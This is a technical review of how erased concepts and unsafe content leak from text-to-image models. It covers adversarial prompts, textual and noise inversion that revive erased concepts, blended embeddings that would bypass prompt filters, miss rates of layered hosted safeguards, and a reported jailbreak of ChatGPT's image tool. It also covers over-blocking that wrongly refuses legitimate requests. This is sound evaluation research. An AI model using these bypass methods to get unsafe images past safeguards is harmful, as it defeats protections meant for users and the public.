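Rating violent or sexual pictures can distress people. Testers can avoid this by working out most of the procedure with harmless stand-ins, such as churches. When a test requires real unsafe content, raters should know what to expect and be free to stop. Lv and colleagues let their annotators skip any sample, and Qu and colleagues labelled all the images themselves to avoid exposing others. But skipping can bias the result. If raters skip the most graphic pictures, the missing answers will cluster at the unsafe end of the path, so testers should report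 how many pictures raters skipped at each weight.

### Measuring perceived change

A yes-or-no question shows when raters recognise a concept but not how quickly the picture changes before and after that point. Psychologists measure such changes by asking people to compare pictures.

Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion*, did this for 108 scenes from Stable Diffusion XL. For each scene, they kept the prompt fixed and made 200 pictures by interpolating between two noise samples along an arc. They then selected ten roughly evenly spaced pictures using LPIPS, the network that Karris and colleagues used to measure smoothness. In an online experiment, 1,113 people saw three pictures at a time and chose which of two was more similar to the third. An algorithm then placed the ten pictures on a line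 so that the distances between them matched these judgements as closely as possible.

The human ordering of the pictures had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the LPIPS ordering. This supports using LPIPS as a first approximation, but the two orderings sometimes differ. Pettini and colleagues found occasional sudden jumps even with up to 1,000 interpolation steps, so adding steps does not always remove them.

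Their experiment measured similarity within a scene whose subject was always a fish, so it doesn't show the weight at which a new concept appears. But the same method could work for blended prompts with fixed noise. Raters would only compare pictures, so they would not need to agree on a definition of a church. If the barn changed gradually but the share of "church" answers rose suddenly, the jump would come from how people categorise the pictures, not from the pictures themselves.

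### When raters disagree

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, the largest recent study of how people differ in judging unsafe generated images. Its 637 raters were spread evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. They judged 1,000 prompt-image pairs involving bias, violence or sexual content, and each pair received 20 to 30 or more ratings. On five-point scales, raters scored how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it. They first saw only the prompt and could then choose to view or skip the image.

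Agreement among raters was low, at 0.24 after correcting for chance, partly because the researchers deliberately picked pairs on which earlier raters were split. The figure describes borderline cases, not unsafe images in general. Because every rater saw the prompt before the image, it is also unclear how much of the disagreement came from the prompt and how much from the image.

Differences between groups of raters were consistent but mostly modest. When raters scored harm to themselves, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. These probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53, respectively, when raters estimated harm to others.

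Small differences between rater groups can still change whether an individual picture is judged safe. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias-related pairs that the remaining raters marked as safe. A test with five raters from similar backgrounds could therefore miss pictures that another panel would count as leaks, particularly when the blocked concept is a stereotype.

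Automatic detectors and trained raters do not settle such cases either. LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma and the majority vote of raters trained in a safety policy each classified between 24% and 34% of the pairs as unsafe, but all three agreed that a pair was unsafe in only 9% of cases. They agreed that 51% were safe and disagreed on the remaining 40%.

Adding raters reduces errors from careless mistakes, but disagreement over ambiguous pictures calls for a different response. If raters each make independent mistakes on 10% of pictures, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% with three raters and 0.9% with five. But careful raters might split evenly on whether a barn with a stubby tower is a church. More raters would then measure the split more precisely without producing a correct answer.

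Repeating some pictures later in the session helps to distinguish careless raters from a vague concept. A rater who changes their answer on an obvious church was probably inattentive. Raters who repeat their own answers but differ from one another are probably using different standards. Carelessness should also cause some disagreement at every interpolation weight, including the endpoints, while a vague concept should cause most of it around the weights where the concept emerges. If a more precise instruction, such as "count it as a church only if you can see a cross or a steeple", removes most of the disagreement, the original definition was too loose.

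Many benchmarks discard this information. Qu and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, and Lv and colleagues revised or removed sets that remained ambiguous after discussion. This works for training or comparing detectors on clear cases, but in a path test it would remove or conceal many of the pictures in the middle, where the leak interval may begin. Testers can keep the individual votes instead. If 60% of the pictures at $t = 0.4$ show a church by majority vote but only 20% do so unanimously, the reported leak rate at that weight depends heavily on how many raters must agree.

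## Detecting leakage by inversion and internal probes

A path test can only find leakage at the blends that testers try. Inversion starts from the other end. The auditor takes a picture of the erased concept, keeps the model's weights fixed, and has a computer search for an input that makes the model produce that picture. In general terms, the search looks for

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \; d\big(G_\theta(u),\, x\big)$$

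where $x$ is the target picture, $G_\theta(u)$ is what the fixed model makes from the input $u$, and $d$ measures how much the two differ. $U$ is the set of inputs that the search may use. What a success means depends mostly on $U$.

### Prompts, embeddings and starting noise

If $U$ contains only text, inversion produces a prompt that anyone can type, even if it looks like gibberish. This kind of inversion is the most informative about what ordinary users could generate, because the prompt works wherever the model accepts text, unless a filter blocks it.

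Textual inversion instead searches for a continuous embedding, which serves as the vector for a new word that can be used in a prompt alongside ordinary words. Nobody can type this vector, so using it requires software that accepts vectors directly. People who run an open model have such software, and many use it harmlessly, for example to teach a model what their dog looks like. Blending two prompt embeddings requires much the same access.

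The search can also look for starting noise, with the prompt left empty. Users of hosted services normally can't supply their own noise, since a seed number, where offered, only selects one of the software's random samples. Image editing is an exception. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that editing tools often convert an uploaded picture into noise and generate a new version from it, so a user could revive an erased concept unintentionally. Because that user already has a picture of the concept, the result is more worrying as evidence about the model than as a new source of forbidden pictures.

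### How often each kind of input succeeds

Weng and colleagues compared all three kinds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, after erasing ten everyday things such as airplanes, cats and trucks with ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains the model to resist adversarial prompts. They then used an object detector to count the pictures that showed the erased thing. When the prompt named the thing, it appeared in 96% of the unedited model's pictures. The table gives the percentages for the erased models.

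| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding found on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding found on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Noise found on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Noise found on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

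Receler's training against adversarial prompts was effective against those prompts, but it helped less against attacks on embeddings and hardly at all against attacks on noise. An auditor who tested only text would have ranked Receler far above UCE, even though the two perform equally badly when the noise is chosen well.

The empty prompt explains part of this, because it leaves guidance with no difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions to amplify. UCE changes only how the denoiser processes text, so its edit has very little effect when the prompt is empty. That would also explain why noise found on the original model works just as well on the UCE model. When Weng and colleagues named the erased object in the prompt, the noise succeeded less often, apparently because naming the object triggers the edit. Noise found on the erased model still succeeded in more than half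 of the pictures.

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested noise inversion on a wider range of erasure methods, 12 in all, and on four kinds of target (nudity, a painter's style, objects and celebrities). Each erasure method was tested only on the kinds of target it was meant for. The target pictures came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table compares the paper's method with the text-based search that had the highest average. It gives the percentage of attempts in which a classifier recognized the erased concept, first averaged over eight erasure methods and then for STEREO alone.

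| Concept | Text search, average | Noise, average | Text search, STEREO | Noise, STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 50 | 90 | 10 | 78 |
| Garbage truck | 39 | 79 | 6 | 66 |
| Parachute | 57 | 89 | 6 | 80 |
| Tench (a fish) | 32 | 75 | 2 | 66 |
| Van Gogh's style | 47 | 67 | 0 | 46 |
| Nudity | 57 | 92 | 25 | 97 |

On some of the weaker edits, the text search worked slightly better than the noise search, reviving churches in 98% of cases compared with 92%. The noise search had a clearer advantage on the edits that developers designed to withstand attacks. STEREO had also appeared resistant when Lu and colleagues tried textual inversion.

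The effect also occurs with denoisers other than Stable Diffusion's. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a transformer-based image model. The edited model produced no recognizable parachutes with ordinary prompts, but it produced them in 42 of 50 cases with recovered noise.

### Does the search find the concept or build it?

We could conclude little from these numbers if inversion could make any model produce any picture. A starting latent has 16,384 values, as many as the compressed picture, so in principle the search could store the church in the noise and use the denoiser as little more than a decoder. The model would then draw a church even if its weights held no information about churches.

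Textual inversion is less open to this objection. A single word vector has 768 numbers, about a twentieth as many as the latent, and must produce the concept from fresh random noise each time, so it can't hold the details of one particular church. The search may still exploit some quirk of the edited model, but running it on the original model and then testing the result on the erased one limits this risk. Weng and colleagues found embeddings this way, which means the embeddings could not have been tailored to the edits. They still brought the object back in 41% of pictures for ESD and 36% for UCE, but for Receler they did no better than a plain prompt.

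A more direct control is to invert something that the model never learned. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) found that textual inversion worked much worse for a handwritten digit that they had left out of a small model's training. It also worked poorly for film characters that were scarce in Stable Diffusion's training data. They give example pictures and no rates, but the pictures clearly indicate that a word vector mostly brings out what the model has already learned.

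The corresponding control for noise initially went badly. Xiang and colleagues ran ordinary noise inversion on an untrained denoiser with random weights, and a classifier still recognized Van Gogh's style in 48% of the results and the right celebrity in 86%. An earlier version of their own method, which inverts more accurately, did even worse, at 60% and 88%, because its better search was more effective at carrying the picture through.

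This is a serious problem for the noise results in *M-ErasureBench*, which also rest on ordinary inversion. If a network that has learned nothing can score 86% on a face, a rate of 93 to 95% doesn't prove that the erased models still encode the concept of an airplane. Weng and colleagues propose a remedy that, at one early step, replaces the part of the latent where the object is forming with fresh noise. This reduced the reproduction rate from 93% to 35% for ESD, from 94% to 42% for Receler and from 95% to 54% for UCE. Much of the object evidently came from the latent, and the erased models often didn't redraw it once that part was replaced.

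TINA+ tries to exclude such false recoveries by checking the route from picture to noise. Adding noise to a latent should change its squared length in a predictable way. If the clean latent has squared length $S_0$ and a share $a$ of the signal's variance is left, the expected value is

$$a\,S_0 + (1-a) \times 16{,}384$$

For example, with $S_0 = 10{,}000$ and $a = 0.5$, the expected squared length is 13,192. On the original Stable Diffusion, the recovered routes roughly followed this curve. On the random network, the squared length moved in the opposite direction. TINA+ therefore penalizes routes that fall far below the curve. It also replaces the first stretch of the route, where inversion is least reliable, with a direct jump to a noisier version of the picture. With both changes, the recovery rate on the random network fell to 0% for both Van Gogh and the celebrity. The rates in the table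 above come from this stricter version, so they are much better evidence than those from ordinary inversion.

These comparisons still don't show how much of the 90% for churches is memory of churches. Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty to suppress this particular failure, and a random network is an easy case. A harder control is missing, which is a model trained on millions of pictures that include walls, towers and windows but no churches. Such a model might well rebuild a church from suitable noise using its general ability to generate images.

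### How likely is the recovered noise?

Another possible safeguard against reading too much into inversion results is to check whether the model could plausibly have started from the recovered noise. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues did this in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) for nine erasure methods and six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They inverted pictures of each erased concept, regenerated them, and measured the quality of the copies and the likelihood of the noise. On average, the copies were close to the originals for every method.

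The likelihood test compares pictures of the erased concept with ordinary photographs. Its score is the distance between the first group's noise and truly random noise, divided by the same distance for the second group. A score of 1 means that the erased concept leads to noise as typical as that of ordinary photographs. In an illustrative example, a hypothetical model that had forgotten the concept well scores 43. The highest score for any real erased model was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. Many scored about the same as the unedited model, and some fell below 1.

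"Likely" means less here than it seems to, however. For random noise of this kind, the negative log-likelihood of a sample $z$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

so it depends only on the length of $z$. Take a random sample and sort its 16,384 numbers from smallest to largest. The sorted version has exactly the same likelihood, although no random draw would ever come out sorted. Noise with a church hidden in its pattern could pass this test as long as its length was right. A low score therefore rules out noise of a freakish size, but not noise that carries the picture.

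Rusanovsky and colleagues also found that many different noise samples can produce the same picture. Starting the search from different unrelated photographs, they recovered at least ten distinct samples for each of five pictures per concept. An edit that blocked one of these samples would leave the others. The samples were far apart but not unrelated. Their average cosine similarity was 0.42 for a Van Gogh picture and 0.31 for a tench, whereas independent samples of this size would be very close to 0. They presumably all share some trace of the picture, at least of its layout.

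To test whether inversion can reproduce any image equally well, the researchers cut a single picture of a church into small squares and shuffled them. On a model with churches erased, the squared error of the shuffled picture's copy was at least ten times the usual level for intact pictures. The noise recovered by inversion was also less typical. Random samples have an average negative log-likelihood of about 23,250, give or take 90, while the intact church came out slightly low at 23,050 and the shuffled one far too high at 23,890. Inversion therefore reproduces some images better than others. But when the researchers put the squares of the copy back in order, its CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, even though a classifier no longer recognized it. This suggests that inversion can recover much of an image even when the model has surely never seen one like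 it.

### Looking inside with a sparse autoencoder

Internal probes avoid some of these problems by examining the denoiser's activations. An activation vector is hard to interpret directly, because each number takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n$$

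The $d_i$ are fixed directions called features, and $b$ is a constant. For any given $h$, nearly all the $z_i$ are zero, and the network is trained to reconstruct $h$ from the few that aren't. One feature might respond to fur and another to wheels, but features don't necessarily match human concepts.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) used this tool to audit edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers trained the autoencoders on the original model, then used them to compare it with the edited versions. To isolate a concept, they used pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with and without it, such as a cat and a dog on the same pavement. Suppose a feature responds more strongly to the cat than to the dog, by 2.0 in the original model. A difference of 0.2 in the edited model would mean that the edit has suppressed the feature,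 while a difference of 1.8 would mean that the feature has persisted.

They then added the original model's typical "cat" response on 30 suppressed features to the edited model's activations, without changing its weights or the prompt. They used the same values for every prompt and tested on scenes that had not been used to choose the features. As a control, they added the same values to random features. A concept counted as recovered if it appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than with the control and the difference was statistically significant.

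The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts. In 11 of the 78 combinations, too few prompts qualified for the test, mainly because the edited model still drew the concept when asked. The researchers recovered the concept in 40 of the other 67. They recovered objects and nudity in 26 of 28 combinations, but artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos in only 14 of 39. The total of 40 is somewhat generous because the researchers tried two rules for choosing the layers on the same test scenes and counted a success under either. One rule alone succeeded in 22 combinations and the other in 37.

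Boosting the features that persisted did little to recover the concept, although they are the more obvious places to look for a remaining trace of it. Under one of the two layer rules, boosting them brought the concept back in 4% of pictures on average, compared with 22% for suppressed features and 2% for random ones. An intact "cat" feature in an edited model is therefore weak evidence that cats will reappear.

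Persisting features may still accompany visible leakage when an edit is weak. Their effect was largest for two methods, SPEED (16%) and SDErasure (11%), and below 2% for the other four. The same two methods account for ten of the 11 combinations that dropped out before the test. But two methods are too few to establish a link, and the audit did not measure whether models with more persisting features leak more often under new prompts.

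The successful recoveries are also hard to interpret as evidence that the edited model retained the concept, because the missing information came from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that the added direction could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. They conclude that the audit measures how the edited model responds to the direction they supply, and leave open how much of the concept it has retained. The result does show that later layers can often still turn a "cat" signal into something catlike, so the edit must have acted largely by weakening that signal.

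Some pictures that passed the detector were only catlike, showing cat fur without a cat. For the painter Seurat, one recovery rate fell from 94% to 19% when the researchers let the classifier choose "a pointillist painting" as an alternative. The model had recovered pointillism, the technique of painting with dots, more than Seurat's own style.

New tests gave weaker results. For cats erased with UCE, the earlier rate was 76%. When the researchers fixed the procedure in advance and used new pictures, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with none of 48 with random features. This was below their own threshold for recovery. Human raters looked at 20 pictures from each group and found a recognizable cat in the requested scene in 10 of them, compared with one in the control group. In a trial on a FLUX.1 model from which another method had erased the English springer, the counts were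 11 of 48 and 8 of 48 for the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A concept may still be present even when an attempt to recover it fails. Thirty features were usually not enough to recover the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, but adding the full average difference between the activations brought back the brushwork more often. Styles may be spread over more features than objects are.

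### The worst input and the region between prompts

Inversion searches for the input most likely to produce the blocked concept, while a path test samples blends of two known prompts. A high success rate for inversion therefore doesn't predict how often blends of a barn prompt and a church prompt would show a church. The path test needs only two prompts and a model that accepts their blended embeddings, with no example images or search. It also shows the blending weight at which the concept appears, which inversion can't.

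A model that withstands inversion still needs a path test, because inversion doesn't cover the blends between prompts. Textual inversion changes a word vector before it enters the text encoder, whereas interpolation mixes the 77 rows that the encoder outputs, and most mixtures match no output that a single new word could produce. Noise inversion with an empty prompt doesn't change the prompt embedding at all. Even a search over the blends can miss one that leaks. STEREO's low rate under textual inversion is therefore not an upper limit on what might appear halfway between two prompts.

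The two methods coincide if the set $U$ contains only blends of two prompts. The search then varies only the interpolation weight, and the worst input is the weight with the highest rate of churches. Testers who report that rate have to account for having selected the highest of several. Suppose a model never leaks and the detector wrongly flags 5% of pictures. With 11 weights and ten pictures at each, there is a 63% chance that the detector flags two or more pictures at one weight or more, an apparent leak rate of at least 20% there. New pictures generated at the selected weight from fresh noise would show whether the peak is real.

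## What leakage means for public image models

Most people who use a public image model can only type a prompt, so they cannot blend prompt embeddings themselves. How much the results on blended prompts matter for a model therefore depends on which inputs its developer allows.

### Levels of access

Open weights give users the most control. Anyone who downloads the model can feed a blend of embeddings to the denoiser. They can also leave out the prompt filter and the output checker, which makes filter cut-offs largely irrelevant. The noun-pair count, the tests of erased models and the inversion studies all relied on this kind of access, so their findings apply directly to the models they tested.

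Someone with an unfiltered model can also type the unsafe prompt, which is easier than blending. Leakage from blended prompts therefore matters mainly for open models whose developers filtered the training data or erased a concept, because a blend may work on them when the typed prompt fails. Even those protections may not last, since users can easily reverse safety fine-tuning on open models, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

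Some interfaces let users attach weights to prompts, such as 0.6 for a barn and 0.4 for a church. One way to implement this is to blend the embeddings. Another is to run the denoiser once per prompt and combine the predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z) + s \sum_i w_i\,[\epsilon_\theta(z, c_i) - \epsilon_\theta(z)]$$

The denoiser is not linear, so this generally differs from its prediction for a blended embedding, and the noun-pair percentages may not apply. The operator can still check each prompt as text before mixing. Refusing the church prompt blocks every path that ends at that prompt. But two permitted prompts could still combine to produce a forbidden third concept, as "butter" and "fly" produced a butterfly. No known study has counted how often this happens on such an interface.

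Most hosted services accept only text and images, so users cannot submit embeddings interpolated between two prompts. They can still write a graded series of sentences, but the service can check each one. Studies that used typed prompts therefore apply best to these services. TwoHamsters, for example, included the hosted model GPT-image-2. In June 2026, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026), the security company Mindgard got sexualised and violent pictures from ChatGPT by slightly changing a harmless-looking prompt.

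Hosted models may also generate images differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an autoregressive image generator, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. The curve from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not apply to such a model, even if its operator blended prompts internally.

### The layers of a hosted system

*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) identifies four things a service's filters can check: the prompt as typed, the prompt after a language model has revised it, the embedding, and the finished picture. Each filter can refuse the request or change it, and the picture filter can also take the prompt into account.

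The revision step complicates a test with graded wordings because it may turn two neighbouring sentences into almost the same description, or into very different ones. The language model's answers also vary at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and accept it the next time. $F(t)$ is then a probability, and testers have to repeat each prompt to estimate it.

OpenAI has published the most detail about its layers. In March 2025, ChatGPT's language model could refuse to start the image generator, classifiers screened the text and any uploaded pictures, and a reasoning model trained on the company's policies checked the result. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes classifiers that screen requests before a safety reasoning model checks the inputs and the finished picture. For the next version, the company added a joint analysis of prompts and uploaded pictures, which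 could reveal a harmful edit that neither the prompt nor the picture reveals alone.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for prompts written to provoke violations. The main model produced a safe picture in 77.0% of cases, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and an unsafe picture got through in 1.09%. The unsafe rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ordinary requests are much less likely to cause violations, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

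How much each layer matters depends on the content. Sexual prompts produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. For hateful prompts, the model mostly produced something acceptable on its own, and the safeguards blocked 11.9%. No unsafe picture got through in the extremism category, but judging by the percentages, it had only 39 prompts, so the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 7%. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

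Google discloses less. Google DeepMind mentions data filtering, labelling and adversarial testing for its image model Nano Banana 2. Its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a video model, refers to "advanced production filters" without explaining them. Developers who pay for direct access can adjust some filters, but apparently not all. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, TKR_Josh reported switching off every adjustable filter and still getting refusals.

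Outside testers can compare services' behaviour without knowing how their filters work. On a set of risky prompts, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives a safe rate of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro tended to rewrite prompts to make them safer, whereas Seedream either blocked a request or let it through, sometimes with very disturbing results. On a graded series of prompts, a service that rewrites them could keep producing barns even after the user has asked for a church. A service that only blocks would be more likely to show churches until it starts refusing.

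### When two filters miss the same pictures

Suppose a prompt filter and an output checker each miss 10% of unsafe requests. If their errors are independent, the checker also misses 10% of what the prompt filter let through, so together they miss 1%. If they fail on exactly the same requests, the second adds nothing and they still miss 10%. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

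where $m_1$ is the first filter's miss rate and $m_{2|1}$ is the second filter's miss rate among the requests that the first one missed.

OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 shows where a real system lies between these extremes. The researchers ran adversarial prompts, had an automated grader pick out the pictures that broke the rules, and recorded which layers would have caught each one. In standard mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules, compared with 464 of 6,944 in thinking mode, where the model reasons before drawing. The table gives miss rates for the rule-breaking pictures in per cent. The last column is calculated from the two separate miss rates.

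| Mode | Prompt layer | Image layer | Both layers | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.8 | 12.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Thinking | 52.2 | 23.1 | 12.5 | 12.0 |

The two layers' errors overlapped only slightly more than they would have if independent, so the second layer helped a lot. A blended embedding would bypass the prompt layer. If the image layer did as well on blends as on ordinary prompts, the miss rate in standard mode would rise from 3.9% to 12.7%.

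An average over many prompts can hide a larger overlap between filters' errors on the difficult ones. Suppose half of all unsafe requests are clear cases and half are borderline, and each of two filters misses 2% of the clear cases and 18% of the borderline ones. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each half, 1.6% of all unsafe requests get past both filters, as do 3.2% of the borderline ones. The middle of a path from a barn to a church contains many such borderline cases.

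In each mode, about 0.9% of all the pictures in OpenAI's test broke the rules and got past both layers. Thinking mode reached this figure despite weaker detection because it produced far fewer bad pictures. However, the test counts a harmful picture as safe if the grader and the filters all fail to recognise it. TwoHamsters reported an 84% failure rate for GPT-image-2, apparently the model behind Images 2.0. That rate is so much higher partly because the benchmark uses different prompts and its own definition of "unsafe". For example, a picture of a syringe and white powder may not break OpenAI's rules.

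### How unsafe training images affect the output

Filters on a hosted service have no effect when someone runs an open model without them. Friedrich and colleagues therefore tested how much developers can achieve by removing unsafe images before training. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the training data.

The model was PRX, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that uses the language model T5-Gemma as its text encoder. The 7.94 million training pictures all came from other image models, and the classifier LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers removed these pictures for one version and duplicated them for others to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%. They also trained on smaller samples. Each model generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 from adversarial prompts in nine categories of harm and 1,000 from harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage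 of pictures that LlavaGuard flagged as unsafe.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share of training pictures | All prompts | Adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 16.6 | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| 7.9 million | 1.2 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| 8.2 million | 5.0 | 25.5 | 28.2 | 1.0 |
| 8.6 million | 9.6 | 26.4 | 29.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 9.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
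| 100,000 | 1.2 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 1.4 |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe pictures, but with diminishing effect. Raising the unsafe share of the data from zero to 1.2% increased the rate of unsafe pictures by four percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% increased it by less than one. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but a very similar pattern. With harmless prompts, the rate stayed around 1% whatever the training data, so a developer who tests only ordinary prompts would not notice the problem.

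The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 pictures led to an unsafe rate of 20.6% when mixed into 7.9 million and 26.2% when mixed into one million. But training for a fixed number of steps also repeats each unsafe picture more often when the dataset is smaller. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a model with a 0.6% unsafe share for twice as long. Its unsafe rate barely changed (18.4% against 18.8%), which supports the explanation that the share matters more, though they ran this test only once.

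### The floor that remains with clean data

The most important number in the table is the 16.6% for the model trained without any flagged pictures. To test whether LlavaGuard had missed many unsafe ones, Friedrich and colleagues kept only pictures that four different classifiers all considered safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. A model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web did worse, at 23.1%, so the artificial origin of the pictures was not to blame.

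The text encoder accounts for part of the floor. With clean training data, the rate was 14.7% for a model that used CLIP and 9.6% for one that used SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to weaken its unsafe associations. This is a reduction of about 35%. The researchers emphasize the 42% reduction relative to T5-Gemma, but the comparison with ordinary CLIP better isolates the effect of the retraining. SafeCLIP also lowered the rate from 18.5% to 13.0% when the training data still contained the 1.2% of pictures that were unsafe.

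They then tried to remove the unsafe part of the T5-Gemma embeddings directly. They averaged the embeddings of 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, took the difference as the "unsafe direction", and deleted each prompt's component along it. This did not lower the rate, which was 15.6% before, 16.8% after, and 15.4% when they deleted a random direction instead. Poppi and colleagues had more success on FLUX.1, but they pushed embeddings towards the safe side, whereas deleting a component only makes an embedding neutral in that direction. The failure also fits Park and colleagues' finding that unsafe terms spread over many directions.

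Friedrich and colleagues conclude that much of the floor comes from the image generator's ability to combine harmless things into something unsafe. They infer this by ruling out other explanations, but a small experiment by Kale and colleagues shows that image models can combine concepts they learned separately. Models trained on separate photographs of blond people and of people with glasses could draw blond people with glasses, although the training data contained no examples. Blended prompts also combine concepts, so clean training data would probably not stop all leakage along a path, though nobody has measured this.

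The floor also varies with the starting noise. Friedrich and colleagues used the clean model to make 16 pictures for each of 256 test prompts, with different starting noise each time. Of these prompts, 57% produced no unsafe pictures, 40% produced both safe and unsafe ones, and 2% produced only unsafe ones. Overall, 15.6% of the pictures were unsafe, but someone who tried each prompt 16 times would get at least one unsafe picture for about 43% of the prompts. A prompt that produced no unsafe pictures in 16 attempts could still have an unsafe rate of up to 17%.

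The exact floor is uncertain too. The researchers trained the clean model with five random seeds and made five sets of pictures with each. The unsafe rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% and averaged 17.7%, compared with an average of 21.8% for the model trained on 1.2% unsafe data. In each model's published grid, the first row and first column contain the same five numbers. This looks like a copying error, so both averages may be slightly off.

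### What this means for filtering training data

Filtering is worthwhile but achieves less than Rando and colleagues had hoped. In this experiment it reduced the share of unsafe pictures on adversarial prompts from 22.8% to 18.3%, a drop of about a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues report removing 35% of the risk, but their baseline is the version in which they had artificially raised the unsafe share to 5%.

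Filtering affected nudity and sexual content most consistently, and hate and self-harm hardly at all. A category's share of the data was a poor guide to its influence. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures in the original data but added 0.8 percentage points to the output rate, while nudity made up 27.9% and added 1.8. Developers with limited time would therefore do better to choose which categories to filter by their measured effect than by their size.

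Filtering did not measurably reduce quality on ordinary captions. That test would not show whether a model had become worse at permitted but unusual subjects, such as medical illustrations or classical nudes.

Later training can undo much of the benefit. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe, the clean model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and that of the 9.6% model rose from 26.4% to 32.2%. Better and more realistic pictures may be more likely to count as unsafe. This could also explain why unsafe rates rose by about six percentage points a year across 17 open models released between 2022 and early 2026. Developers should therefore measure safety again after fine-tuning, even if the new data are harmless. Open models pose a further problem because their users do the fine-tuning.

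### The cost of stricter filters

A stricter safeguard also blocks more legitimate pictures. Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and erasure methods that resist attacks tend to damage unrelated concepts. OpenAI measured this trade-off for its 2025 image generator by comparing its prompt and output filters alone with the same filters plus refusals by the chat model. The table gives the results in per cent.

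| Test prompts | No unsafe output, filters only | No unsafe output, with refusals | No wrongful refusal, filters only | No wrongful refusal, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adversarial testers | 95.5 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Automated adversarial tests | 96.9 | 97.5 | 89.9 | 83.0 |
| Realistic scenarios | 92.9 | 93.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

On prompts from human testers trying to probe the limits of the policy, the extra layer reduced unsafe outputs by 1.6 percentage points and increased wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. In realistic scenarios, both changes were only 0.3 points.

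Even such a small change can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand sought unsafe content and both changes of 0.3 points applied, the extra layer would prevent three unsafe outputs per million requests and wrongly refuse about 3,000 harmless requests. OpenAI's users make more than three billion images a week, according to JOPR's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*.

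Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm the filter is meant to prevent. OpenAI designed its 2025 classifier for uploaded photographs to be cautious about whether a person might be a child. In a test, it recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but a fifth of the pictures it put in that category did not belong there. An adult who looks young may therefore be unable to edit a holiday photograph. Such errors seem reasonable to accept when the aim is to prevent the sexualisation of children, but much less reasonable when it is to keep churches out of pictures.

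Over-blocking affects some users more than others. Someone in the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained in *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, that the model refused ordinary product pictures. A developer of a virtual fitting room described similar trouble in *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*. These complaints can't show how common the problem is, but they identify businesses whose requests any test of over-blocking should include.

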